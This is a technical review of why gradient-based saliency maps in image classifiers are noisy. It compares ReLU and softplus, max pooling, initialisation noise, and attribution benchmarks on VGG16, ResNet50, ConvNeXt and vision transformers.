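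Kim and colleagues proposed instead that the noise arises because networks fail to filter out irrelevant features. If a background feature has a positive value in the forward pass, the ReLU lets it through and later lets its gradient back through too. In Inception V4, another convolutional network, small background gradients in the upper layers grew as they moved back toward the image.

They also argued that the noise is not true detail because saliency marked the random patch in their CIFAR-10 images. But every image had the same patch, so nothing in training penalised sensitivity to changes in it. If changing the patch would change the output, a nonzero gradient there is correct, even though the patch was irrelevant to the task.

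A second experiment by Kim and colleagues supports their own hypothesis more directly. They outlined the objects in 100 CIFAR-10 images and switched off hidden activations in random order, either on the object or on the background. Switching off object activations reduced the correct class's lead over the other classes much more than switching off background activations. Yet when they inspected the feature maps by eye, background features seemed to remain about as often as object features. They left counting these features to future work.

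They set the threshold for their remedy, Rectified Gradient, at the 98th percentile, so about 2% of the units in each layer pass any gradient back. To test it, they removed the most or least important pixels from the CIFAR-10 images, retrained the network and measured its accuracy. Lower scores are better in both columns.

| Method | Most important pixels removed | Least important pixels removed |
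|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Saliency | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| DeepLift | 0.5519 | 0.3928 |
| Rectified Gradient | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

Saliency did no better than a random order. Rectified Gradient did best and kept the ordinary backward rule for max pooling, so a map can improve on this test without any change to pooling. Multiplying by the input accounts for most of the gain in the first column, and the threshold seems to matter more in the second. But a threshold that blocks 98% of units removes noise from every source, so its success doesn't confirm that irrelevant features cause the noise.

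### Replacing ReLU with softplus

Mehrpanah and colleagues isolated ReLU better in their 2025 study, by training networks that differed only in the activation function. They replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth function with a parameter $\beta$ that sets how sharply it bends:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1 + e^{\beta x}\big), \qquad \frac{d}{dx}\,\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta x}}$$

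As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU. The derivative of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while that of softplus rises gradually. A row of four values close to zero shows what this does to a gradient:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value entering the activation | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Derivative of ReLU | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Derivative of softplus, β = 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

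If ReLU's inputs alternate between positive and negative and the incoming gradient is 1 everywhere, ReLU returns a gradient that alternates between 1 and 0. A layer that skips every second position returns the same gradient, but ReLU does so without downsampling the feature map. Half of this gradient's power lies outside its constant part, compared with less than 1% for softplus.

Mehrpanah and colleagues extend this to whole networks. Their theory connects two kinds of frequency: how fast the output changes as pixel values change, and how fast the gradient changes from one pixel to the next. They approximate a trained network by a kernel, a function that compares the input image with each training image. For very wide ReLU networks, the kernel resembles $e^{-|d|}$, where $d$ is the difference between the two images. Its slope jumps from 1 to −1 at $d = 0$.

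Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so the difference $d$ changes gradually across the picture. Where $d$ passes through zero, the gradient jumps from one pixel to the next, and this jump contains high frequencies. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus gives a smoother kernel, which removes the jump. The proof considers a single training image and treats $d$ as linear near the crossing, so it shows why softplus should help but not by how much.

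To measure the effect, they introduced expected frequency, the average spatial frequency of a map weighted by power:

$$\mathrm{EF}(e) = \int \omega\, S_e(\omega)\, d\omega$$

Here $S_e(\omega)$ is the share of the map's power at frequency $\omega$, averaged over all directions. If a map has 80% of its power at 2 cycles per image and 20% at 50, its expected frequency is 11.6. Moving another 10% of the power to 50 cycles raises it to 16.4.

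Before the Fourier transform, they replace each pixel's gradient with its rank within the image. This makes the measure independent of the gradient's overall size, unlike a slope fitted to raw wave strengths. But it also makes fluctuations among thousands of nearly zero values count as much as fluctuations among large ones. A map with a few strong, well-placed patches and a faint, uneven background could therefore have a high expected frequency even though it looks clean.

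The networks were small, with five layers for Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. On Imagenette, saliency had an expected frequency of 0.390 × 10⁻⁴ with ReLU and 0.202 × 10⁻⁴ with softplus at β = 0.9. Expected frequency also rose with β on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, where each experiment used ten random starts.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In a plot of repeated Imagenette runs, Mehrpanah and colleagues show values between roughly 3.25 and 4.25 × 10⁻⁴ over the whole range of β. These values are about ten times as large as those in the other result, and they fall by closer to a quarter than a half.

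Accuracy also complicates the comparison, because softplus networks learn more slowly. To compare equally accurate classifiers, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a validation accuracy of 60% on Imagenette, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on Fashion-MNIST, but 60% is low for ten classes. When they removed the cap and trained for about 200 epochs, the smoother networks ended with lower accuracy and still had fewer high frequencies, but the trend was less clear.

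Kim and colleagues' hypothesis does not predict this result. The derivative of softplus is never zero, so softplus lets every feature through, relevant or not. If unfiltered features were the main source of high frequencies, softplus should have made the maps noisier. A network trained with softplus might learn to filter features another way, but the sharp bend in ReLU is the simpler explanation.

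### Batch normalisation, skip connections and training

Mehrpanah and colleagues also added batch normalisation and skip connections (the shortcuts in ResNets) to slightly deeper networks. Batch normalisation clearly increased the high-frequency content in most cases, while skip connections increased it only slightly. Softplus lowered it in every combination. Changing the number of layers from four to seven made little difference.

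The effect of batch normalisation must be indirect. After training, it multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another, so its backward pass cannot create a pattern within a channel. But it tends to centre the ReLUs' inputs near zero, so neighbouring positions are more likely to fall on opposite sides of the bend, as in the row above. Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest another possibility, that batch normalisation helps networks learn fine detail.

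On their conference poster, Mehrpanah and colleagues call ReLU the largest contributor to high-frequency content. Muzellec and colleagues say much the same of max pooling. Neither group tested the other's proposed cause. The 2025 paper does not mention pooling layers, and it compares activation functions in otherwise identical networks, so any pooling or striding was the same across them. The fall from 0.390 to 0.202 therefore shows that ReLU matters when pooling and striding stay fixed, but not whether it matters more than they do.

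A smooth activation function does not help in every architecture. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a vision transformer on Imagenette with ReLU and with GELU, the smooth function that transformers normally use. Expected frequency was 0.239 × 10⁻⁴ with ReLU and 0.248 × 10⁻⁴ with GELU, although the theory predicts a lower value for the smoother function. They suggest that transformers correspond to a different kernel. GELU also bends more sharply than the softplus in the main experiment. Near zero, its slope changes about as fast as that of softplus with β = 3.2. This could explain why the two values were so close, but not why GELU's was higher.

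Training can change the gradient without any change to the layers. For a network with one layer, $f(x) = H(w^T x)$, Bhusal and colleagues derive a limit on how much saliency can change when the image moves from $x$ to $x'$:

$$\lVert \nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x) \rVert \le \max_z |H''(z)|\ \lVert w \rVert^2\ \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

For softplus, the maximum of $|H''|$ is $\beta/4$, whereas ReLU has no finite maximum because its slope jumps. The limit also depends on the size of the weights, which are learned during training. In experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training concentrated the saliency maps on fewer pixels. The Gini index is 0 for a uniform map and close to 1 when a few pixels hold almost all the saliency. It rose from 0.49 to 0.68, while accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.5%.

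Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, compared softplus with a higher learning rate. They trained ResNet50 on Imagenette and searched for the small change to each image that most altered the direction of its saliency map. The sensitivity score for this change ranges from 0, when the map stays the same, to about 2.

| Version of ResNet50 | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
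|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ordinary training | 77% | 0.61 |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 |
| Softplus inserted after training | 10% | 0.00 |
| ReLU, high learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |

A high learning rate stabilised the maps as much as softplus did, without the need to replace the ReLUs. The proposed explanation is that it steers training towards solutions where the output changes less abruptly. However, the experiment measured stability, not spatial frequency. In the 2025 study, the learning rate changed the shape of the frequency curves but not their general behaviour at high frequencies, so stability and spatial frequency may respond differently to it.

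Inserting softplus after training gave perfectly stable attribution maps, but the network's accuracy on the ten classes was no better than chance. Replacing max pooling with average pooling without retraining could have the same effect.

### The explanation gap

If ReLU networks really have sharp bends, smoothing the map afterwards changes what it describes. Mehrpanah and colleagues treat methods such as SmoothGrad as explanations of a smoother substitute network $\tilde f$, and define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the two gradients over the data:

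$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde f) = \int_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x) \rVert_2^2\, dx$$

The substitute is usually implicit, so they estimate the gap from the change in expected frequency:

$$\Delta\mathrm{EF}(e) = \big|\mathrm{EF}(\nabla f) - \mathrm{EF}(e)\big|$$

The table gives the results for the small Imagenette networks, all multiplied by 10⁴.

| Method | Expected frequency, ReLU | Gap, ReLU | Expected frequency, softplus | Gap, softplus |
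|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency by about a quarter in the ReLU network but produced a gap of 0.104. Training with softplus lowered it further and produced no gap. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore recommend changing the network rather than the map, although this means explaining a different and often less accurate network.

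The estimated gap is a weak measure of faithfulness. It compares only average frequencies, so moving a map to the wrong side of the image would not change the gap. Mehrpanah and colleagues list this insensitivity to shifts as an advantage. Integrated Gradients has a gap of only 0.007, yet it measures contributions relative to a baseline and can give a very different map from saliency. Grad-CAM had the largest gap on an ImageNet-trained ResNet50, 0.130, because it is smoother than the gradient at the image. Yet at the last feature maps of that network, it splits the class score exactly, apart from the bias and Grad-CAM's final ReLU.

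### True detail or artefact?

The two explanations conflict over high frequencies in the gradient. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that these frequencies reflect what the network relies on, so removing them misrepresents the network. Muzellec and colleagues argue that they are mostly artefacts and that FORGrad improves the map by removing them. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes the question as unresolved.

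Part of the conflict comes from using "faithfulness" in two senses. The explanation gap measures how closely a map agrees with the gradient, so saliency is perfect by definition and FORGrad can only do worse. FORGrad can still raise the insertion-deletion score, which does not measure that agreement.

The rest of the noise depends on how far from an input the derivative still predicts the output. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) traces a bias in these methods to their use of the gradient. The derivative of $\sin(\omega x)$ is $\omega\cos(\omega x)$, so differentiation magnifies fast waves more than slow ones. If a network has one input $x$ and the output $\sin x + 0.01\sin 100x$, the slow and fast waves each contribute 1 to the slope at $x = 0$, although the fast wave's amplitude is a hundred times smaller.

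| Change in the input | True change in the output | Predicted from the full slope | Predicted from the slow wave's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The fast wave is a real property of this network, and predictions for tiny changes are wrong without it. For a large change, including it doubles the prediction and makes it much less accurate. These waves appear as a pixel's value changes, not across the image, but the 2025 theory connects the two kinds, so both groups could be right about the same gradient.

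An experiment on a trained network could measure how often each view is right. It would split the gradient at FORGrad's cut-off into a low-frequency part and a high-frequency part, then change the image along the high-frequency part alone, in growing steps. The output has to match the gradient's prediction for the smallest steps, so the informative steps are about as large as the changes in removal tests. If the output still follows the prediction at that size, the network relies on fine detail that FORGrad hides. If the response levels off much earlier than it does along the low-frequency part, the high frequencies describe small ripples in the output that matter little when pixels are removed.

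The Taylor-expansion test of Muzellec and colleagues did not settle whether the network really responds to high frequencies, because the changes it used may have contained few of them. Adversarial attacks give some reason to expect such a response, but ordinary attacks are not limited to high frequencies.

### Noise inherited from the initial weights

Two networks with the same layers, data and accuracy can still have very different gradients. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on Imagenette from different random weights. The copies reached accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each image, they computed the mean gradient $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at every pixel across the copies, and defined a signal-to-noise ratio:

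$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert_2}{\lVert \sigma \rVert_2}$$

The ratio for the plain gradient was 0.589, so the variation between copies was about 1.7 times as strong as the average map. Only about a quarter of the power in a typical copy's gradient was common to all of them. Thirty unrelated maps would give a ratio of about 0.18, because averaging would not cancel them completely. Across three architectures and two datasets, the plain gradient's ratio ranged from 0.44 to 0.59.

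Other attribution methods varied too. The table gives the ratios on Imagenette, where the VGG19 networks used softplus instead of ReLU. SmoothGrad here averages Integrated Gradients maps.

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| DeepLift | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 |
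| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

SmoothGrad maps can look clean and still depend heavily on the network's random initial weights. With softplus, VGG19's gradients still varied about as much as those of ResNet18 with ReLU. This noise is therefore different from the high-frequency content that softplus reduced in the small networks, and some of it is coarse. For one picture of a golf ball, the region marked by a single copy of the network hardly overlapped with the region marked by the average.

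Random initial weights cause only part of the variation. When Woerl and colleagues gave every ResNet18 the same initial weights, the ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830, but the maps still differed because of random choices during training, such as which images were grouped in a batch. Replacing batch normalisation with another kind of normalisation barely changed the ratio, from 0.694 to 0.702.

Averaging the maps of separately trained networks reduces the noise that differs between them by a factor of the square root of the number of networks, so averaging 30 improves the signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5 times and averaging 50 about 7 times. Anything the networks share remains, including mistakes. A checkerboard from skipped positions could survive, because it falls on the same positions in every network. The scatter from max pooling depends on what each network has learned, so much more of it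 should average out.

The average is useful for finding which features of the data predict a class, as in medical research. It is less suitable for explaining one network's decision. If one ResNet18 responds to the grass and the other 29 do not, a faithful map of that network should mark the grass. Woerl and colleagues stress that variation between maps does not make any of them wrong. A gradient can therefore look arbitrary because of the initial weights and still be faithful to its network.

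### How the causes combine

A gradient can be written as a sum over all paths from a pixel to the class score. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) separates each path's contribution into constant weights and factors that depend on the input, and names ReLU and max pooling as sources of the latter:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{\text{paths}} \Big(\prod \text{weights}\Big)\Big(\prod \text{derivatives of ReLU and max pooling}\Big)$$

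Each derivative in the second product is 0 or 1, so a path contributes nothing to the gradient if any ReLU on it is inactive or any max-pooling step selects a different input. Replacing ReLU with softplus and max pooling with average pooling turns these zeros and ones into fractions. Strides determine which paths exist. The initial weights and training determine the first product and, through the activations, which paths contribute to the gradient. Batch normalisation affects both products.

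The factors multiply, so the effect of changing one depends on the others. The next table gives the share of the gradient's power outside the constant part for one activation layer followed by 2×2 pooling with a stride of 2. The figures hold for independent, normally distributed values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an incoming gradient of 1 for every window.

| Activation | Max pooling | Average pooling |
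|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 77% | 50% |
| Softplus, β = 0.9 | 76% | 13% |

With max pooling, softplus makes almost no difference because the pooling layer has already sent the gradient to only one position in four. With average pooling, softplus reduces the share from 50% to 13%. Changing only the activation in this example would therefore make ReLU seem unimportant, even though it causes most of what remains after the pooling is changed. Real networks also have many ReLUs that are not directly followed by pooling, and softplus can help there regardless of the type of pooling used elsewhere.

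Woerl and colleagues came closest to testing max pooling and ReLU together. They trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST with one to four convolutional layers, with and without max pooling and with and without ReLU, training each design from 20 random initialisations. Adding either max pooling or ReLU clearly lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, by similar amounts. Adding layers also lowered it, while widening them raised it. But the ratio measures agreement between networks, not high-frequency content or faithfulness.

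A test of faithfulness could use the same design, with equally accurate networks for each of the four combinations of ReLU or softplus with max or average pooling. If the gap between saliency and RISE shrank only when both ReLU and max pooling were replaced, neither would be the main cause on its own.

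## Gradients in ConvNeXt, vision transformers and networks designed for smooth gradients

Several widely used networks have no max pooling, so they allow a rough test, without new training, of whether max pooling is the main reason gradient-based maps score below perturbation-based ones. If it is, the gap should be smaller in these networks. It was smaller in the scores that Møller and colleagues published in 2026, but mostly because RISE, the perturbation-based method, did worse in these networks. Saliency got its lowest score in ConvNeXt, which has no max pooling.

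### How the four networks shrink an image

| Network | How it shrinks an image 224 pixels wide | Max-pooling layers | Activation | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Five 2×2 max-pooling layers, stride 2 | 5 | ReLU | None |
| ResNet50 | 7×7 convolution, 3×3 max pooling, then strided convolutions in three blocks | 1 | ReLU | Batch |
| ConvNeXt | 4×4 convolution with stride 4, then three 2×2 convolutions with stride 2 | 0 | GELU | Layer |
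| ViT-B/16 | A single cut into 16×16 patches | 0 | GELU | Layer |

ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, turns the image into 196 tokens, one for each patch in a 14×14 grid, and adds one class token (*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, 2025). Each token is a list of numbers. In an attention layer, every token collects a weighted average of all the tokens, and the network computes the weights from the tokens. Layer normalisation rescales each token using the mean and standard deviation of its own numbers.

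ViT cuts an image into patches and multiplies each patch by the same weights, which is a convolution with a 16×16 window and a stride of 16. It therefore has a strided layer, although Muzellec and colleagues describe transformers as having neither max pooling nor striding. In the strided layers of ViT and ConvNeXt, the windows are exactly as wide as the stride, so they neither skip pixels nor overlap. This rules out two of the causes of checkerboard patterns.

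The weights can still produce a pattern. If the smooth gradient 4, 3, 2, 1 arrives at a layer with windows two positions wide and weights of 1 and −1, the layer returns

$$4,\ -4,\ 3,\ -3,\ 2,\ -2,\ 1,\ -1$$

This row alternates at every position, even though the layer takes no maximum and skips nothing. A network without max pooling can therefore have a very rough gradient.

### The 2026 scores

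Møller and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images for each network. They replaced deleted pixels with zeros and started insertion from a blurred image. The last two columns give the difference from RISE.

| Network | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | RISE | Saliency minus RISE | Integrated Gradients minus RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.532 | −0.236 | −0.219 |
| ResNet50 | 0.396 | 0.397 | 0.568 | −0.172 | −0.171 |
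| ConvNeXt | 0.158 | 0.332 | 0.253 | −0.095 | +0.079 |
| ViT | 0.325 | 0.456 | 0.336 | −0.011 | +0.120 |

Integrated Gradients trails RISE in the two networks with max pooling and leads in the other two, which appears to fit the pooling explanation well. Saliency's gap also follows the expected order, from VGG16 with five max-pooling layers to ViT with none.

The scores themselves look less favourable. On average, Integrated Gradients scored only 0.04 higher in the networks without max pooling than in those with it, while RISE scored 0.26 lower. About 87% of the change in the gap between them comes from RISE's lower score. Saliency also scored 0.10 lower on average without max pooling.

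Ra-NEM, the trained method of Møller and colleagues, reached 0.468 on ConvNeXt and 0.506 on ViT, so high scores were possible where RISE did badly. They suggest that RISE did badly because smooth masks suit VGG16 and ResNet50 but make it harder to explain networks that work on patches. The scores of other methods with smooth or coarse maps support this. These methods include Smooth Pixel Mask, which searches for a smooth mask that preserves the prediction, and Information Bottleneck Attribution, which adds noise to find out which information the network needs.

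| Method | VGG16 | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.532 | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.502 | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.254 |
| Smooth Pixel Mask | 0.474 | 0.436 | 0.251 | 0.384 |
| Information Bottleneck Attribution | 0.522 | 0.531 | 0.311 | – |

All four methods scored lower on the patch-based networks. The reversal could therefore result from a change in either the quality of the gradient or how well smooth maps suit the network.

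### Different fillings on ConvNeXt

Integrated Gradients' lead on ConvNeXt also depends on which fillings the test uses. RISE did better in the earlier comparison of fillings, which used the same filling for insertion and deletion. Integrated Gradients leads only when the test uses zeros for deletion and blur for insertion, as in the main results.

| Method on ConvNeXt | Zeros for both | Blur for both | Zeros for deletion, blur for insertion |
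|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.253 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.332 |

If all three columns come from the same maps, subtracting them shows where the lead comes from. Deleting with zeros instead of blur improves Integrated Gradients' deletion area by 0.172 and RISE's by 0.055. Inserting on blur instead of zeros raises Integrated Gradients' insertion area by 0.141 and lowers RISE's by 0.014.

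The likely reason is that Integrated Gradients produces scattered maps. Turning scattered pixels black damages a picture badly, while blurring them hardly changes it. Adding scattered sharp pixels to a blurred picture also restores detail across the whole object. Both halves of the main test therefore use the filling that favours scattered maps. Møller and colleagues compared fillings only on ConvNeXt, so it is unclear whether the larger lead on ViT has the same cause.

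Muzellec and colleagues (2024), who used zeros for both halves, found no clear winner in either network. RISE scored 0.13 and Integrated Gradients 0.11 on ConvNeXt, while on ViT they scored 0.18 and 0.19. RISE had led by 0.17 on ResNet50. The gap shrinks in both studies, but only the newer study shows a clear reversal.

### Why the scores are hard to compare between networks

The insertion-deletion score depends on the network as well as the map. Suppose a network gives a class the probability $p$ as long as it sees enough of one region, and 0 otherwise. The region covers a share $s$ of the image. A perfect map ranks all the pixels of the region first, and its score is

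$$p\,(1 - s)$$

The amount of the region that counts as "enough" cancels out when one subtracts deletion from insertion. The network's confidence and the size of the region do not:

| Network | Probability on the full image | Share of the image it uses | Score of a perfect map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 10% | 0.81 |
| B | 0.9 | 40% | 0.54 |
| C | 0.6 | 10% | 0.54 |

Saliency scores lower on ConvNeXt than on ResNet50, but this could be because ConvNeXt is less confident or uses more of the image, so it does not prove that Saliency's map is worse on ConvNeXt. Comparing methods within one network avoids part of this problem, but the size of the gap between their scores still depends on $p$ and $s$, and RISE can suit one network better than another.

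Comparing these four networks also cannot isolate the effect of pooling, because other differences divide them in the same way. The two with max pooling use ReLU, while the two without it, ConvNeXt and ViT, use GELU and layer normalisation. ConvNeXt and ViT are also newer designs that usually come with newer training recipes. If pooling had no effect and the two networks where Integrated Gradients leads were a random pair, there would be a one in six chance that they were the two without max pooling.

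Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 attribution methods on eight convolutional networks and transformers, using the same data and settings. The methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not transfer reliably to transformers, and the differences went well beyond a split between gradient-based and perturbation-based methods. For example, Grad-CAM++ failed in transformers where every token attends to all the others, which is consistent with its low score on ViT in the 2026 results.

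### Saliency in ConvNeXt

ConvNeXt is the hardest case for the claim that max pooling is the main cause of poor saliency maps. Saliency scored 0.158 in ConvNeXt, less than half of Integrated Gradients' score. Integrated Gradients beat saliency by 0.174 in ConvNeXt and 0.131 in ViT, but by only 0.017 in VGG16 and 0.001 in ResNet50.

Møller and colleagues also measured how much each map changes when the image changes slightly:

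| Method | VGG16 | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.923 | 0.893 | 2.667 | 0.846 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.975 | 1.360 | 1.756 | 1.104 |

Saliency was about three times as unstable in ConvNeXt as in the other networks. If the derivative changes that quickly, it is accurate only over a short range and predicts the effect of removing pixels poorly. Averaging the gradient along a path should then help, as it seems to do in ConvNeXt. But instability cannot be the whole explanation, because Integrated Gradients improved on saliency even in ViT, where saliency was most stable. Integrated Gradients also multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between image and baseline, which may help in both networks.

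### FORGrad on ConvNeXt and ViT

If FORGrad mainly removed noise from max pooling, it should do little for ConvNeXt or ViT. An appendix by Muzellec and colleagues gives the insertion-deletion scores:

| Method | ConvNeXt | With FORGrad | ViT | With FORGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Guided backpropagation | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
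| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| VarGrad | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| SquareGrad | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| RISE | 0.13 | – | 0.18 | – |

The average gain over the seven gradient-based methods was about 0.06 on ResNet50, 0.05 on ConvNeXt and 0.02 on ViT. For saliency, the filter closed half of the gap to RISE on ConvNeXt, a slightly larger share than on ResNet50, but only 0.01 of the 0.09 gap on ViT.

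Muzellec and colleagues attribute the small benefit on ViT to its smoother gradients and its lack of max pooling and striding. Max pooling is not necessary for a benefit, since ConvNeXt benefits without it. ConvNeXt's strided convolutions may cause the high frequencies in its gradients, but so may anything else that can make gradients less smooth.

The smallest differences in the table mean little. The search for the best cut-off can choose not to filter, yet Integrated Gradients fell from 0.11 to 0.07 on ConvNeXt. The chosen cut-off evidently did not carry over to the test images, so a gain of 0.01 or 0.02 on ViT could also be chance. (The 2026 re-test of FORGrad gives no separate results for these two networks.)

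### Attention and layer normalisation

Transformers have their own reasons for unreliable gradients. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, write each layer of a ViT as a linear operation that depends on the input, plus a constant:

$$F(X) = L(X)\,X + B$$

In attention, for instance, $L(X)$ contains the attention weights. Since $L$ itself changes with $X$, the derivative has two parts:

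$$D_X F = \underbrace{L(X)}_{\text{effective transformation}} + \underbrace{\big(D_X L(X)\big)X}_{\text{operator variation}}$$

The effective transformation describes what the layer did to this input, and the operator variation describes how that transformation would change if the input changed slightly. In a network of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling, the operator variation is zero almost everywhere, because small changes do not switch a ReLU or move a maximum. It is generally nonzero in attention, layer normalisation and GELU.

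If an attention layer averages two tokens with the values 1.0 and 0.5, weighting them by the softmax of four times their values, its output is 0.94.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Effective transformation | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Operator variation | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| Full derivative | 1.09 | −0.09 |
| Loss predicted by the effective transformation | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Loss predicted by the full derivative | 1.09 | −0.05 |
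| Actual loss when the token is set to zero | 0.50 | −0.04 |

Both estimates are far too high for the first token, although the effective transformation comes closer. For the second token, the full derivative is almost right. Setting this token to zero raises the output because attention shifts to the larger value. Operator variation is therefore a real property of the network, and omitting it can make a prediction worse.

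Wróbel and colleagues drop it because it can amplify unstable, high-frequency parts of the gradient. They say they aim to explain the transformation behind a prediction, not the network's sensitivity to tiny changes. The disagreement over FORGrad was about much the same choice.

Layer normalisation has a second effect that dropping the variation does not remove. It divides each token by its standard deviation, and the backward pass divides the gradient by the same number. For the same incoming gradient, a token with a standard deviation of 0.1 gets a gradient ten times as large as one with a standard deviation of 1. The size of a token's gradient therefore partly reflects how much the numbers in that token vary.

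### Patch grids

Patches cause a more familiar problem. The backward pass of the patch layer gives each patch the gradient

$$\sum_k g_k W_k$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient of the token's $k$th number and $W_k$ is the 16×16 filter that produced it. Every patch uses the same filters, so their texture can repeat every 16 pixels, and the gradient can jump at the edges between patches. Wróbel and colleagues found grid patterns that remained even after they had removed the operator variation, and blame both the patch layer and attention.

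Their method, DAVE, removes these patterns by averaging. It flips, rotates and shifts copies of the image slightly and adds noise. It then computes the effective transformation for each copy, reverses the flip, rotation and shift, averages the results, and multiplies the average by the image. The shifts can reach a tenth of the image's width, or about 22 pixels, so the grid falls in different places and largely cancels out. DeepDream's small shifts reduced checkerboards for the same reason.

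They tested DAVE on 500 mosaics, each made of four images from different classes. The table shows the percentage of positive attribution that fell in the correct quarter, where chance is 25%. DeiT and DeiT III are ViTs trained with other recipes, and DINO learned its features without labels.

| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT III-B | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 32.7 | 30.3 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
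| SmoothGrad | 34.3 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 39.9 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 37.0 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 63.5 | 65.8 | 51.3 |

Gradient times input was barely better than chance in four networks without max-pooling layers, so poor gradients don't require max pooling. But the test measures localisation, and attention connects all four quarters of the mosaic, so the score for one class may depend on the other images. Some attribution outside that class's quarter could therefore be correct.

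Wróbel and colleagues also tested two of the networks by removing pixels from the input images, starting with the least important. The class probability stayed high for longer with DAVE than with the other methods, which suggests that its maps are more faithful as well. These scores are for the complete method, so they do not show how much of the improvement comes from dropping the operator variation, removing the grid or adding noise.

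Other transformers can have different gradient patterns. Swin limits attention to small windows, and Nishankar and colleagues describe textures in its gradient maps that line up with these windows. This observation comes from looking at the maps, so it does not show how much the pattern lowers faithfulness. A smoother activation does not necessarily help either, since GELU did not help in the small transformer of Mehrpanah and colleagues.

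### 1-Lipschitz networks

Some networks build better gradients into the training. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input:

$$\lVert f(x) - f(z) \rVert \le \lVert x - z \rVert$$

The gradient of a 1-Lipschitz network never has a norm greater than 1. *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022) enforces this limit layer by layer, by constraining the weights and replacing ReLU with a function that sorts pairs of values. Sorting keeps both values, so it passes on the whole gradient, whereas a ReLU blocks part of it.

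The constraint limits the size of the gradient but does not make it smooth. For example, $|x|$ is 1-Lipschitz, but its derivative jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Max pooling with non-overlapping windows is also 1-Lipschitz, so Serrurier and colleagues could have kept it. Most of their networks instead use L2-norm pooling, which outputs the square root of the sum of squares in each window. Its gradient is proportional to the values in the window. For the earlier window of 1.00, 0.99, 0.20 and 0.10, the gradient is 0.70, 0.69, 0.14 and 0.07.

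The training loss adds a further condition. For two classes with the distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[f(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(m - y f(x))_+\big]$$

The first two terms push the average outputs for the classes apart. The last term penalises images on the wrong side of the decision boundary or within a margin $m$ of it. This loss corresponds to an optimal transport problem, which pairs images of one class with images of the other to minimise the total distance.

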